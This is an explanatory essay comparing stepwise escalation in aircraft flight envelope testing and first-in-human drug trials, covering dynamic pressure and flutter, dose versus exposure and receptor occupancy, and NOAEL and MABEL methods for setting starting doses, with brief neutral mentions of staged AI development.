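# Step-by-step escalation in flight testing, first-in-human drug trials and AI development

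## What stepwise escalation is and when it can work

Stepwise escalation is a way of testing something dangerous whose limits nobody yet knows. The testers begin at a level they have good reason to think harmless, check the results, and go up by a planned amount only if those allow it. Test pilots routinely use it to find out how fast and how hard a new aircraft can safely fly, and clinical researchers to find out how much of a new drug people can safely take.

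An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and load factors at which its testers have cleared it to fly. (Load factor is lift divided by weight. In a turn at a load factor of 3, the wings carry three times the aircraft's weight and the pilot feels 3 g.) Designers calculate the envelope they want before the aircraft is built, but a new type's first flights keep to a small part of it, with moderate speeds and gentle turns. Pilots and engineers then raise the limits in planned steps, a process called envelope expansion. They work through a series of test points, each a planned combination of speed, altitude and manoeuvre. The pilot flies each point and the engineers assess it before the next. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, describe how the US Air Force and NASA do this at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers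 in a ground control room monitor whether the aircraft stays within its test limits, and they use their measurements to predict how it will behave at the next point.

A phase I trial is the earliest stage of testing a drug in people. Its main purpose is to find out whether they tolerate the drug and at what doses; whether the drug works is mostly tested in later phases. The first-in-human trial is the phase I trial in which people receive the drug for the first time. Most participants are healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs that damage DNA are usually tested in patients instead. The researchers divide the participants into cohorts, which are small groups each assigned one dose level. In the usual design, according to the antibiotic-development partnership GARDP, some participants are randomly chosen to receive a placebo, and neither the participants nor the staff are told who has received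 what.

EUPATI's *Phase I Clinical Studies*, a teaching text for patients, describes the single ascending dose design. Each volunteer takes one very low dose, and if no safety concern appears, the trial continues with a slightly higher one, and so on up to the maximum that the trial allows. In a multiple ascending dose design, volunteers take the drug repeatedly, and each new cohort gets more than the last. Repeated doses can build up in the body, so the European Medicines Agency (2017), in its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, asks that single doses should already have covered the exposure that researchers expect from repeated ones. Exposure is how much drug reaches the blood, measured as either the peak concentration or the concentration summed over time. The contract research company Celerion (2022) says the standard programme has five to seven single-dose cohorts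 and three to five multiple-dose cohorts.

AI developers also say they work in stages, training a more capable system, testing it, and then deciding how widely to release it and what to build next. Some have published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place.

### Where the two practices come from

Pilots call their version the build-up approach. It developed within test flying, and the best-known early case is the Bell X-1, a rocket aircraft that Charles Yeager flew at gradually higher Mach numbers (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) in the late summer and autumn of 1947, until he passed the speed of sound on 14 October. Much of the method is still craft knowledge. Hashii and Thompson present theirs as hard-won lessons from training generations of engineers, on aircraft from the X-29 research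 plane to the F-35. Jespersen (2021), in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, gives the working definition of a US Navy test pilot and instructor, in which test points move in increments from lower to higher perceived risk.

In drug testing, one of the first written schemes for raising a dose came from cancer medicine and was named after the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Researchers adopted a modified version, which starts by doubling the dose and then uses smaller increases until each dose is a third larger than the last. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, found it still the most common scheme in the single-drug cancer trials they reviewed from 1997 to 2008. They think it has lasted partly because patients, investigators and ethics committees can all understand it,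 and because it needs little statistical work. *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin* describes the rule usually used with it. Three patients start at a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of animals, and if none of them has a side effect severe enough to limit the dose, the next three get a higher dose. A cancer trial of this kind continues until it finds the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. Trials in healthy volunteers also raise the dose in steps but stop earlier, because the European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for a maximum tolerated dose in people who have no illness to treat.

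### The choices in every scheme

Anyone planning an escalation, whether in a flight test or a drug trial, has to work out what to increase, where to start, how large each step should be, what to measure, how long to wait before the next step, and who decides whether to take it.

The escalation variable is the quantity raised from step to step. In a drug trial this is the dose, though the European Medicines Agency tells researchers to consider the expected exposure whenever they consider dose. A flight test may have several escalation variables at once. A sample plan that Jespersen discusses gradually increases load factor, airspeed, and the size and frequency of the pilot's control inputs. The starting point has to rest on evidence from outside the test, because the test has not yet produced any. This evidence comes from structural analysis and ground tests for an aircraft, and from studies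 in animals and human cells for a drug.

The European Medicines Agency says the protocol, the trial's written plan, should state the largest factor by which the dose may rise from one cohort to the next and the time between cohorts. It also says staff should measure the effects they expect from the drug's pharmacology and routinely check the heart, breathing, blood and nervous system for unexpected ones. Any review group that helps decide whether to continue must put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves to a higher dose. Flight testers make the same choices in a test plan, and sometimes include a longer pause. Hashii and Thompson suggest "stop and consider" points at which the whole team discusses what it has learned, for instance after testing to 80% of the design's load limit and before going to 100%.

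It is better to write all this down early, because a run of clean results is a poor time to start deciding what would count as a bad result.

### A boundary and a warning

A small model with invented numbers shows how the choices depend on each other. Harm begins when the escalation variable reaches 100. From 90 upwards, there is a warning sign that does no damage in itself, such as a vibration that is slow to die away or a slight change in a blood test. The testers start at 55 and know neither of these numbers.

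| Start | Step | Levels tested | What the testers meet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 55, 70, 85, 100 | Harm, with no warning |
| 50 | 15 | 50, 65, 80, 95 | The warning, at 95 |
| 55 | 10 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | The warning, at 95 |
| 55 | 5 | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | The warning, at 90 |

The team in the top row did escalate stepwise. All three of its results were clean when it went to 100, and it could not have learned from them that the next step was different from the earlier ones. Steps of 5 end at 90, with ten units to spare, but require eight tests.

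In general, suppose the warning begins at level W, the boundary is at B and each step has size s. The last clean test was below W, so the next one is below W + s. If s is no larger than the gap B − W, the next test is also below B, so the testers meet the warning before the harm wherever they started. If s is larger than the gap, the outcome depends on luck. If the starting point is random relative to the boundary, the chance of skipping the warning is 1 − (B − W)/s, which is one in three for steps of 15 and a gap of 10. The second row of the table shows a team that took the same oversized steps and avoided harm by luck.

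Steps can also turn out larger than planned. A pilot can overshoot the planned speed, and in some drugs exposure rises faster than dose, which is why the European Medicines Agency advises smaller increments for them. If a step can overshoot by up to 3, the planned step from the last level reached can be at most 7, because 7 plus 3 equals the gap of 10.

The model rests on the assumption that more is riskier, which is sometimes false in flight. Jespersen gives the example of the T-6B, a Navy trainer that rolls slowly at low and medium airspeeds. A cautious tester might begin a series of full rolls with a small sideways movement of the stick. The aircraft then spends so long upside down that its nose drops, and it comes out of the roll in a steep dive. A larger input is safer to fly first because it completes the roll sooner and leaves the aircraft in a more predictable attitude. Another trainer,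 the T-38C, has a region at high altitude and low speed where even normal throttle movements can stop an engine, so it is better to begin at a higher airspeed. The line in the model therefore has to run in order of risk, and someone has to work out that order before using the numbers on the line.

### The conditions

Stepwise escalation can work only if a warning sign appears before the harm. If the warning appears only once the harm begins, smaller steps delay the harm but don't prevent it. The European Medicines Agency therefore ties the size of the step to how reliably staff can detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. Flight testers face the same problem with flutter, a vibration that grows because the airflow puts energy into the structure faster than damping removes it. The first test must also be below the level that causes harm, because otherwise no earlier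 test could give a warning. In the 2006 TGN1412 trial, the starting dose was already above that level.

A measurement that differs from what engineers predicted at a test point is a warning even if the response is harmless, because it means that their prediction for the next point is unreliable too. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency says that researchers may need to change their planned doses if the results in people differ substantially from the animal data or simulations. A test with a good prediction can therefore give an earlier warning than one in which people only wait for something to go wrong.

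Each step must be smaller than the gap between sign and harm, but the tests themselves don't reveal how wide that gap is. Clean results at 55, 70 and 85 are equally compatible with a gap of 10 and a gap of 1. To judge whether a step is small enough, testers have to estimate the gap from other evidence, such as structural models or animals' responses to rising doses. A steep dose-response curve means a narrow gap, because a small increase in dose takes people from no effect to a severe one. The European Medicines Agency asks researchers to allow for both the steepness of the curve and their uncertainty about it.

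Even a well-chosen step can fail if the warning sign takes longer to appear than the team waits before the next step. Suppose the sign takes seven days to appear and the team goes up by 5 every two days. The team tests 90 on a Monday and sees nothing. By the following Monday, when the sign appears, it has also tested 95, 100 and 105. The European Medicines Agency describes a similar case, in which a protocol requires 48 hours of safety data but a significant event occurs seven days after the dose. Its remedy is to review the results of all earlier cohorts again at each decision, which catches the late event, although possibly after another cohort has had a higher dose.

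Small cohorts weaken the sign further, because the model has a single boundary but each person's boundary is different. If one person in twenty would show the warning at a given dose, a cohort with six people on the drug has about a 26% chance of including at least one who does. About three times out of four, the researchers would see no warning at that dose. The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to apply its exposure limit to the highest value in any one participant, not to the cohort's average. This helps with variation among the people in the trial but does not account for people outside it.

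Testers must also be able to return to the last safe point. A pilot who sees a bad reading can usually slow down, but doing so can be hazardous too. At high altitude the T-38C has so little spare power that a hard turn at high speed means pulling almost straight down, and Jespersen warns that the aircraft may accidentally go supersonic just as the pilot ends the test point. A drug trial can go back to a lower dose. The European Medicines Agency forbids repeating a dose level that has met one of the rules for stopping the escalation, and allows only a lower or an intermediate dose. But a dose that a volunteer has already received can't be taken back. For intravenous drugs, the agency suggests considering a slow infusion instead of a rapid injection, so that staff can stop partway. If the drug binds irreversibly to its target, stopping the infusion only spares the volunteer the rest of the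 dose.

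## Choosing the quantity to raise: airspeed or dynamic pressure, dose or receptor occupancy

Testers can directly raise only the quantities they control. A pilot sets the altitude and speed, and a doctor sets the dose in milligrams. The damage comes from the force of the air on the wings or the drug's effect on cells, which need not rise in proportion to what the testers set. Similarly, an AI developer decides how much computation to use for training, while the risk depends on what the trained system can do. Small, equal steps in the quantity testers control may therefore include one very large step in the quantity that causes harm.

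### Dynamic pressure and Mach number

True airspeed is the speed at which an aircraft moves through the surrounding air. The air loads depend on this speed and also on the density of the air, since thin air has less mass to push with. Engineers combine the two in the dynamic pressure:

q = ½ρV²

Here ρ is the air density in kilograms per cubic metre, V is the true airspeed in metres per second, and q is in pascals. If the aircraft's attitude and Mach number stay the same, the air forces on it are proportional to q.

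An aircraft flying at a true airspeed of 250 m/s at sea level, where the standard air density is 1.225 kg/m³, experiences a dynamic pressure q of ½ × 1.225 × 250², or about 38 kPa. At 40,000 feet, the density is about 0.30 kg/m³ and q is about 9 kPa. To reach 38 kPa at that altitude, the aircraft would have to fly at about 500 m/s, or 1.7 times the local speed of sound. If a team cleared 250 m/s at 40,000 feet and then flew at 250 m/s near the ground, the load would be about four times as large, even though the second flight would seem to repeat the first.

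Pilots avoid this mistake by working in equivalent airspeed, V√(ρ/ρ₀), where ρ₀ is the density at sea level. It is the speed that would produce the same dynamic pressure at sea level, and in the example it is only 124 m/s at 40,000 feet. An airspeed indicator compares the pressure of air brought to rest in a forward-facing tube with the pressure of the undisturbed air, so after some corrections its reading gives the equivalent airspeed without the pilot having to work out the density.

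Dynamic pressure does not account for the effects of Mach number. As the Mach number approaches 1, the air flowing over parts of the wing passes the speed of sound and forms shock waves, which change where the air pushes and how it responds to a vibration. In *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995), the NASA engineer Kehoe calls transonic flight, at speeds around that of sound, the most critical regime for flutter. Between 1947 and 1956 there were 21 flutter incidents that involved transonic "buzz", a vibration of the control surfaces. When an aircraft climbs at a constant true airspeed, the dynamic pressure falls, but the Mach number can rise because sound travels more slowly in cold air. In the example, it rises from 0.73 at sea level to 0.85 at 40,000 feet, which brings the aircraft closer to the transonic danger even as the load on it falls.

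Test planners therefore treat Mach number as a second axis. One common layout holds it fixed and takes the aircraft down into denser air. These are the values for Mach 0.8 in a standard atmosphere:

| Altitude | True airspeed | Dynamic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 ft | 236 m/s | 8.4 kPa |
| 30,000 ft | 243 m/s | 13.5 kPa |
| 20,000 ft | 253 m/s | 20.9 kPa |
| 10,000 ft | 263 m/s | 31.2 kPa |

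True airspeed rises by only 11% over the whole series, while dynamic pressure nearly quadruples. Equal steps down in altitude raise dynamic pressure by growing amounts, from about 5 kPa to about 10 kPa, so a team that wanted equal steps in dynamic pressure would have to space its test points more closely as altitude decreases.

The other layout stays at one altitude and accelerates. Mach number and dynamic pressure then rise together, so if the aircraft's response changes, the engineers can't easily tell which one caused it. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared both layouts using data from a small experimental wing. NASA designed the wing, which had a span of 1.5 feet, to flutter at a speed an F-15 fighter could safely reach, and flew it attached to one. The flights covered 21 test points between Mach 0.50 and 0.83 and between 10,000 and 20,000 feet.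 At Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots, the wing fluttered and was destroyed.

Lind first analysed the points at each Mach number separately, then pooled all the Mach numbers to predict the flutter speed at 10,000 feet. Pooling violates the prediction methods' assumption of a constant Mach number. He used equivalent airspeed as a rough correction and considered it acceptable for most of these points, but he thought it would be highly suspect for a larger envelope that included transonic and supersonic flight.

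His estimates of the wing's true flutter speeds show the problem even over this small range. Converted to dynamic pressure with a standard atmosphere, they put the onset of flutter at about 37 kPa for Mach 0.75 and about 35 kPa for Mach 0.80. At Mach 0.70 the estimated flutter altitude is below sea level, so the wing could have descended to the sea at that Mach number without fluttering. The wing actually fluttered only near Mach 0.8, and the other estimates rest on a computer model. The flutter boundary is therefore a line on a chart of dynamic pressure and Mach number, and an aircraft's distance from it depends on the direction in which the aircraft is moving across the chart.

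The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) requires a margin beyond the highest dive speeds and Mach numbers in the design. The manufacturer adds 15% to the equivalent airspeed, once at constant Mach number and once at constant altitude, and the aircraft must be free of flutter throughout this enlarged region. Because dynamic pressure depends on the square of equivalent airspeed, the 15% margin raises it by 32%. At constant Mach number, only denser air can produce that increase, and some of the required combinations correspond to altitudes below sea level, where engineers have to rely on calculation or a wind tunnel.

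Even two axes do not capture every danger. Flutter of wings and tails is more likely at high dynamic pressure and at high subsonic and transonic Mach numbers. But flutter of the control surfaces, historically the most common kind, can occur at any speed according to the FAA, and Kehoe mentions cases at 55 miles per hour on home-built aircraft. The amount of fuel also matters, because it changes the mass of the wings and so how they vibrate. A test without flutter at a given speed and altitude therefore applies only to the aircraft as it was loaded, and the FAA wants manufacturers to cover the whole range of fuel and payload, including empty tanks.

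### From dose to exposure

Any harm from an injected drug comes at the end of a chain of causes. The dose determines the exposure. If the drug works by binding to a receptor, a protein through which a cell receives signals, the exposure determines the receptor occupancy, which is the share of receptors that have drug bound to them. Occupancy then determines the effect. None of these relationships has to be linear.

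In the simplest case, doubling the dose doubles the exposure, but exposure rises faster than dose once the body's means of removing the drug begin to saturate. Suppose the body removes 100 × C/(C + 1) mg of a drug per day when the concentration in the blood is C mg per litre, so that removal approaches but never reaches 100 mg per day. If a volunteer receives a constant infusion of 50 mg per day, the concentration settles at 1 mg per litre, where removal equals supply. At 80 mg per day it settles at 4 mg per litre, and at 90 mg per day it settles at 9. The last increase adds an eighth to the dose and more than doubles the concentration. At 100 mg per day, removal never matches supply, and the concentration keeps rising for as long as the infusion lasts.

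Antibodies can have the same problem for a different reason. Cells often take in and break down an antibody together with the receptor it has bound, so at low doses this route clears much of the drug. Once the drug occupies nearly all the receptors, the route can't remove the drug any faster, and the rest stays in the blood longer. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a review of drugs that join an antibody to an immune signalling protein, includes this kind of removal, along with tumours that soak up the drug, among the things a prediction of exposure has to account for. *Targeting TIGIT for Immunotherapy of Cancer* lists the saturation of this route among the factors researchers consider when they choose a dose for later studies.

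The first few cohorts can therefore be misleading, because exposure may rise in proportion to dose right up to the point where it starts to rise faster. Belgium's medicines regulator, the FAMHP, warns in *General aspects regarding non clinical assessment of early phase clinical trials* (2023) that such non-linear behaviour limits how well researchers can predict dose-related toxicity. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises smaller increments for these drugs, particularly in the later parts of the escalation. Exposure can also level off, for instance when the gut can't absorb any more of a swallowed drug. A cohort above that point takes a higher dose without getting more drug into the blood, so the absence of toxicity in that cohort adds little to the evidence of safety.

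For these reasons, EMA's 2017 guideline considers expected exposure more relevant than how the human dose compares with the animal dose. Researchers should compare the exposure they expect at the next dose with the exposures that produced effects in animals or earlier in the trial. They should also set a maximum exposure for each part of the trial. In some cases, such as when they can't measure exposure adequately, they can set a maximum dose instead.

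The choice of quantity can change a safety margin several-fold. *A Minimal PBPK/PD Model with Expansion-Enhanced Target-Mediated Drug Disposition* describes planning for a first-in-human trial of FLT3L-Fc, a drug that makes certain immune cells multiply. The proposed first dose was 0.01 mg/kg, and monkeys had received 3 mg/kg without harm, a 300-fold margin by dose. The margin was more than 220-fold by peak concentration and more than 1,500-fold by concentration summed over three weeks. The peak is the better guide if harm comes from a brief high concentration, and the sum is better if harm comes from prolonged contact with the drug.

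### From exposure to occupancy

Drug molecules continually attach to receptors and come off again. The more drug there is around the receptors, the faster new molecules attach, while the rate at which they come off depends on how many receptors already have drug on them. When the two rates balance,

occupancy = C/(C + Kd)

C is the concentration of free drug at the receptor. Kd, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors, so a drug that binds tightly has a low Kd. The formula assumes that each receptor binds one drug molecule and that binding has reached equilibrium.

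| Concentration | Occupancy | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × Kd | 1% | |
| 0.1 × Kd | 9% | 8 points |
| 1 × Kd | 50% | 41 points |
| 10 × Kd | 91% | 41 points |
| 100 × Kd | 99% | 8 points |

If exposure is proportional to dose, the dose rises tenfold from each row to the next. The first increase hardly changes the occupancy, while the second raises it from 9% to 50%, a difference that the doses alone don't show. By the last row the drug occupies nearly every receptor, so further increases can add almost no effect through that receptor.

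Plans for real drugs show the same flattening. *Translational PK-PD modeling analysis of MCLA-128, a HER2/HER3 bispecific monoclonal antibody* covers doses of a cancer drug from 10 to 480 mg every three weeks and predicts receptor occupancy above 99% from 360 mg upwards. Going from 360 to 480 mg would therefore raise the dose by a third but occupancy by less than one percentage point. EMA asks researchers to consider such saturation when they set the maximum exposure, because they can expect no further benefit once the target is saturated.

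### Occupancy is not effect

Occupancy measures how much drug has bound, but harm comes from the effects that follow. A drug that activates a receptor may have its full effect while most of the receptors are still empty, because each activated receptor can set off many reactions inside the cell. Suppose such a drug reaches half of its maximum effect at a concentration of a hundredth of Kd, and the effect follows the same kind of curve as occupancy. At a tenth of Kd, the drug occupies 9% of the receptors, so a team escalating by occupancy would think it was near the bottom of the range, although the drug already produces 91% of its maximum effect.

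For this reason, *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* says that activating antibodies should typically start far below 10% occupancy. The drug in that study binds to both immune cells and brain tumour cells, and its calculated starting dose gives an occupancy of 0.17%. Later analyses put the occupancy in the TGN1412 trial at about 90%.

Occupancy can also make a dose look more powerful than it is. FLT3L-Fc activates its receptor too, and the researchers predicted that their proposed first dose would occupy 67% of receptors at its peak and about 16% on average over 21 days. But they expected only about 13% of the maximum increase in the immune cells they were tracking. A 10% limit on peak occupancy would have ruled this dose out, while their own limit, 20% of the maximum effect, allowed it. That 13% still meant an eightfold rise in the number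 of those cells, so a small percentage does not by itself show that a dose is mild.

The effect can also rise much more steeply than occupancy. *Immunocytokines in cancer* warns of this for cytokines, immune signalling proteins that can cause severe reactions at exposures that standard animal studies did not predict. Pharmacologists often describe a steep response by raising the concentrations in the formula to a power, as in effect = C³/(C³ + EC₅₀³), where EC₅₀ is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect. A tenfold increase in concentration centred on EC₅₀ then raises the effect from 3% to 97% of the maximum. Without the exponent, the same increase would raise it from 24% to 76%.

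The best solution is to measure the effect directly, and researchers can begin before the trial, with human cells. In *Translational PK/PD and the first-in-human dose selection of a PD1/IL15*, researchers exposed human immune cells to a cancer drug and calculated the concentrations that produced 10, 20, 30 and 50% of the maximum cell multiplication. They based the starting dose on the most sensitive cell type, an approach known as MABEL, for minimal anticipated biological effect level. For the trial itself, EMA recommends including a measure of the drug's effect where appropriate and feasible, to connect the results with the earlier laboratory work and to support decisions about raising the dose.

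Even when a team can measure a drug's effect directly, the doctor still has to set a dose and the team has to predict what that dose will do. The team may also measure the wrong effect, if the drug harms an organ that nobody was monitoring. But the measurement can show early that a prediction was wrong. Flight testers similarly use dynamic pressure and Mach number to lay out the test points, then measure how the structure vibrates at each one.

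### What makes a good escalation variable

Harm should rise with the quantity over the whole range that the testers mean to cover. With load factor, it sometimes doesn't. The F-16, F-18 and F-111 develop a sustained vibration of limited size when they carry certain loads under their wings, and Kehoe reports that it may grow or shrink as load factor and airspeed change. A clean result in a hard turn is therefore little evidence that a gentler one is safe. Receptor occupancy meets the requirement only for harm that comes through the intended receptor. Once that receptor is saturated, a higher dose can still do damage by binding to other molecules, without changing the occupancy figure.

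Testers also have to be able to measure the quantity before they take the next step. Pilots can read airspeed from the instrument panel, but measuring drug concentration requires a blood sample and a laboratory, and occupancy inside a tumour may be available only as the output of a model. The MCLA-128 researchers had estimated one constant in their model from monkey data, with a standard error of 74%. When they varied it over a hundredfold range, the lowest dose that gave more than 99% occupancy moved from 160 to 750 mg.

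Finally, equal steps in the quantity should produce roughly equal changes in effect. A quantity that fails only this criterion is still usable, because testers can space the steps unevenly. For example, to go through 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% occupancy, they would choose concentrations of 0.11, 0.43, 1, 2.3 and 9 times Kd. If exposure were proportional to dose, the dose would rise by a factor of 3.9, then 2.3 twice, then 3.9 again. This spacing depends on an accurate Kd. If the true value were a tenth of the estimate, the first cohort would be at 53% occupancy instead of 10%.

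## Setting the first point: animal data, human cells, ground tests and safety margins

To set the first dose of a new drug, researchers can work down from the highest dose that did not harm animals, or start from the lowest dose that should have any effect on human cells. For the same drug, one of these doses can be thousands of times higher than the other. Engineers preparing a first flight have a great advantage because they can shake, load and measure the actual aircraft before anyone flies it.

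### From an animal dose to a human one

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the first approach in *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005), its guidance for trials in healthy adults. Suppose researchers are developing a drug in tablet form. They give groups of rats 10, 50 or 250 mg per kilogram of body weight, and only the 250 mg/kg group does significantly worse than untreated rats. The no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL) is then 50 mg/kg, the highest dose tested that did no significant harm. Harm might begin at 60 or 240 mg/kg, so the NOAEL depends partly on which doses the researchers chose.

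Deciding what counts as adverse also takes judgement, because an effect that the drug is supposed to have need not count. FDA expects experts to disagree about some cases, and its rule of thumb is to ask whether the effect would be acceptable if the first dose caused it in a healthy volunteer. Absorption matters too. If the rats' exposure levels off above 20 mg/kg because their gut can't take up any more, the researchers should use 20 mg/kg instead of 50.

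Researchers then convert the rat dose into a human equivalent dose. Small animals have more body surface per kilogram than large ones, and toxic doses tend to agree better between species when expressed per square metre of body surface. With FDA's standard factors, 50 mg/kg in a rat is 50 × 6 = 300 mg/m², and 300 mg/m² in a 60 kg adult is 300 ÷ 37, or about 8 mg/kg. Dividing the rat dose by 6.2 does both conversions at once. The divisor is 12.3 for mice, 3.1 for rhesus monkeys and 1.8 for dogs.

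The evidence for scaling doses by surface area comes mainly from 1960s comparisons of cancer drugs across species. Later analyses of the same drugs found a better fit when dose rises with body weight to the power 0.75, instead of the 0.67 that surface area implies. The higher power would convert a dose of 50 mg/kg in a 250-gram rat to nearly 13 mg/kg in a human. The FDA kept surface area partly because it gives the lower dose, and acknowledges that no data show which conversion is best for a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

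If researchers have tested several species, they have to base the calculation on one of them. Suppose that dogs tolerated 10 mg/kg of the invented drug. The human equivalent dose is 5.6 mg/kg, which is lower than the 8 mg/kg calculated from the rats. Researchers use the lowest figure unless there is evidence that another species resembles humans better. Severe harm in a less relevant species can override that evidence. FDA mentions a drug for which the rat was the more relevant animal, but the calculation used the dog because the dogs had a kind of heart damage that staff can't monitor.

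If the starting dose is based only on the rats, the last step is to divide 8 mg/kg by a safety factor, normally at least 10. This gives 0.8 mg/kg, or about 48 mg for a 60 kg adult. The traditional factor of 10 has to cover the chance that people are more sensitive than the animals, as well as harms that animals can't report, such as a headache. FDA recommends a larger factor if the toxicity is irreversible or comes without early signs, if the dose-response curve is steep, or if nobody has yet tried a drug against the same target in people, but how much larger is a matter of judgement. A factor below 10 may be enough for a new drug in a well-understood class.

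The result is a maximum starting dose, and researchers can start lower. The FDA suggests comparing it with the dose that had the intended effect in animals. If rats responded to 2 mg/kg of the hypothetical drug, the human equivalent is 0.3 mg/kg, so a first dose of 0.8 mg/kg would probably already be active. This comparison is especially important for antibodies, whose toxicity may come from too much of the intended effect.

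The calculation also gives less protection for antibodies. FDA advises researchers to scale doses of very large injected proteins, including ordinary antibodies, by body weight alone. A monkey NOAEL of 30 mg/kg then gives a human equivalent dose of 30 mg/kg instead of about 10 mg/kg, and a ceiling of 3 mg/kg on the starting dose.

All of this works only if the animals respond to the drug roughly as people do. Many antibodies bind tightly to a human protein but weakly, or not at all, to the animal version. An animal whose cells the drug can't bind may tolerate almost any dose, so its high NOAEL doesn't show that the drug is safe for people. A safety factor of 10 can't correct this, because the error could be any size. EMA warns that even if a drug binds equally well in both species, the cells may react differently afterwards. This happened with TGN1412, which monkeys had tolerated at much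 higher doses than the volunteers received.

The EMA accepts the NOAEL (the highest dose with no observed adverse effects) as a basis for the first dose, but wants researchers to start from the exposure in the most relevant species, even if another species is more sensitive. For biological drugs, it discourages tests in irrelevant species. Researchers can instead use animals engineered to carry the human target, or test a similar protein that binds the animal's own version of that target.

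### From human cells to a dose

The other approach, MABEL, starts from the lowest concentration that has an effect on human cells, so it relies less on the animal's reaction. EMA also asks for measurements of binding and receptor occupancy in cells from humans and the relevant animal, along with the exposures at which the drug was active in animals. If human cells are 20 times as sensitive as monkey cells, for example, researchers can correct the monkey data by that factor. Where possible, they should then combine all the evidence in a model that predicts the effect of each dose.

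*Translational PK/PD and the first-in-human dose selection of a PD1/IL15* describes the simplest way to convert the chosen concentration into a dose, which is to make it the peak concentration in the blood. Suppose an antibody has 10% of its maximum effect on the most sensitive human cells at 0.01 mg per litre. Just after an injection, nearly all of it is in the adult's roughly 3 litres of blood plasma, so the first dose would be 0.03 mg. If monkeys had tolerated 30 mg/kg, the NOAEL calculation would have allowed 3 mg/kg, or 180 mg for a 60 kg adult, which is 6,000 times the 0.03 mg dose.

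The minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) depends on which effect researchers choose. *An approved in vitro approach to preclinical safety and efficacy evaluation* covers a drug that directs T cells, immune cells that can kill tumour cells, against melanoma. The researchers set the MABEL at 1 picomole per litre, the lowest concentration tested that had a detectable effect. The drug killed the most tumour cells at 100 to 1,000 picomoles per litre. Above 1,000, it also began to kill cells without the melanoma target, which gave the researchers an upper limit.

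A MABEL dose may still depend on an animal, because cells in a dish can't show how long a drug stays in the body. *Translational strategy to support the first-in-human study* describes a T-cell drug whose target isn't found in any laboratory species. The researchers used human cells to predict the drug's effects. To predict how fast people would clear it, they used mice engineered to carry a human receptor that keeps antibodies in circulation. The mice lack the target, so they can't show the extra clearance caused by the drug binding to it. If that clearance is large in patients, their exposure will be lower than predicted, which is safe but may leave them with too little drug.

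The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expects researchers to estimate the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), but not always to start there. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect. Researchers may derive the starting dose from the MABEL, the pharmacologically active dose or the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), depending on how well they understand the target and how far they can trust the animal results. The case for using the MABEL is therefore strongest for a new kind of drug with a poorly understood target and no good animal model. Researchers generally apply a safety factor whichever they use.

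MABEL doesn't always give a lower starting dose than NOAEL. ERY974 is an antibody that makes T cells attack tumours by binding to CD3, a protein on T cells, and glypican-3, a protein on tumour cells. According to *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*, the MABEL calculation gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the NOAEL calculation gave 3.2, and the researchers chose 3. Receptor occupancy would have been a poor guide, because the concentration that occupied 10% of the glypican-3 was about 300 times the concentration that produced 10% of the maximum tumour-cell killing, and the concentration that occupied 10% of the CD3 was about 40,000 times as high as that needed for the same killing.

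### Too low for patients?

In healthy volunteers, a first dose that does nothing wastes little more than time, but a patient with advanced cancer may have no other treatment left and little time to wait. *Mechanistic PKPD modeling to describe cytokine release* criticises MABEL because the first doses can be so far below an effective one that escalation takes a long time and many patients receive too little drug to help them, while later patients still face the risks near the maximum tolerated dose.

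The trial of cibisatamab, another antibody that directs T cells against tumours, began with 0.052 mg. *CEA-CD3 bispecific antibody cibisatamab with or without atezolizumab* reports that the researchers used human cells because the drug does not bind the monkey version of its tumour target and rodents have no version of it. They later gave doses of up to 600 mg, more than 11,000 times the first, without a smaller introductory dose. But they limited the number of patients on the lowest doses by giving each level up to 2.5 mg to a single patient.

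FDA's cancer reviewers looked for this problem in the records of past trials of a set of immune-activating antibodies. They collected the laboratory and animal data, the first doses and the reasons for choosing them, and compared those doses with the ones patients later received with acceptable toxicity. For 44% of the antibodies, the first dose was at least a hundred times lower. That gap is large, but it doesn't prove that all those patients missed an effective treatment, since a higher dose can be safe without being needed for the drug to work.

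The best reply to the critics comes from the same analysis, which found that a tenth of the NOAEL, or a sixth of the highest dose without severe toxicity, would have been an unsafe first dose for several of the antibodies. For 17 drugs that bind CD3, as ERY974 does, the reviewers found that methods based on the NOAEL or on occupancy gave first doses close to or above the maximum tolerated dose.

It may therefore be a mistake to treat all immune-activating drugs alike. In *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection of Immune-Activating Products in Oncology*, FDA toxicologist Saber (2023) applied one simple model to 30 of them. The model calculated a first dose from a target concentration and from how fast the body should clear the drug, which Saber estimated mostly from monkeys. For antibodies with a single target, the calculated doses were 150 to 36,000 times lower than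 doses that patients had received with reasonable safety. For drugs that bind CD3, they were only 4 to 600 times lower, even with target concentrations from suitable cell tests. When the target concentration was an average over all the tests, regardless of relevance, many of the calculated doses were less than three times lower than a dose already given to patients, or were higher than it. Saber describes the analysis as preliminary.

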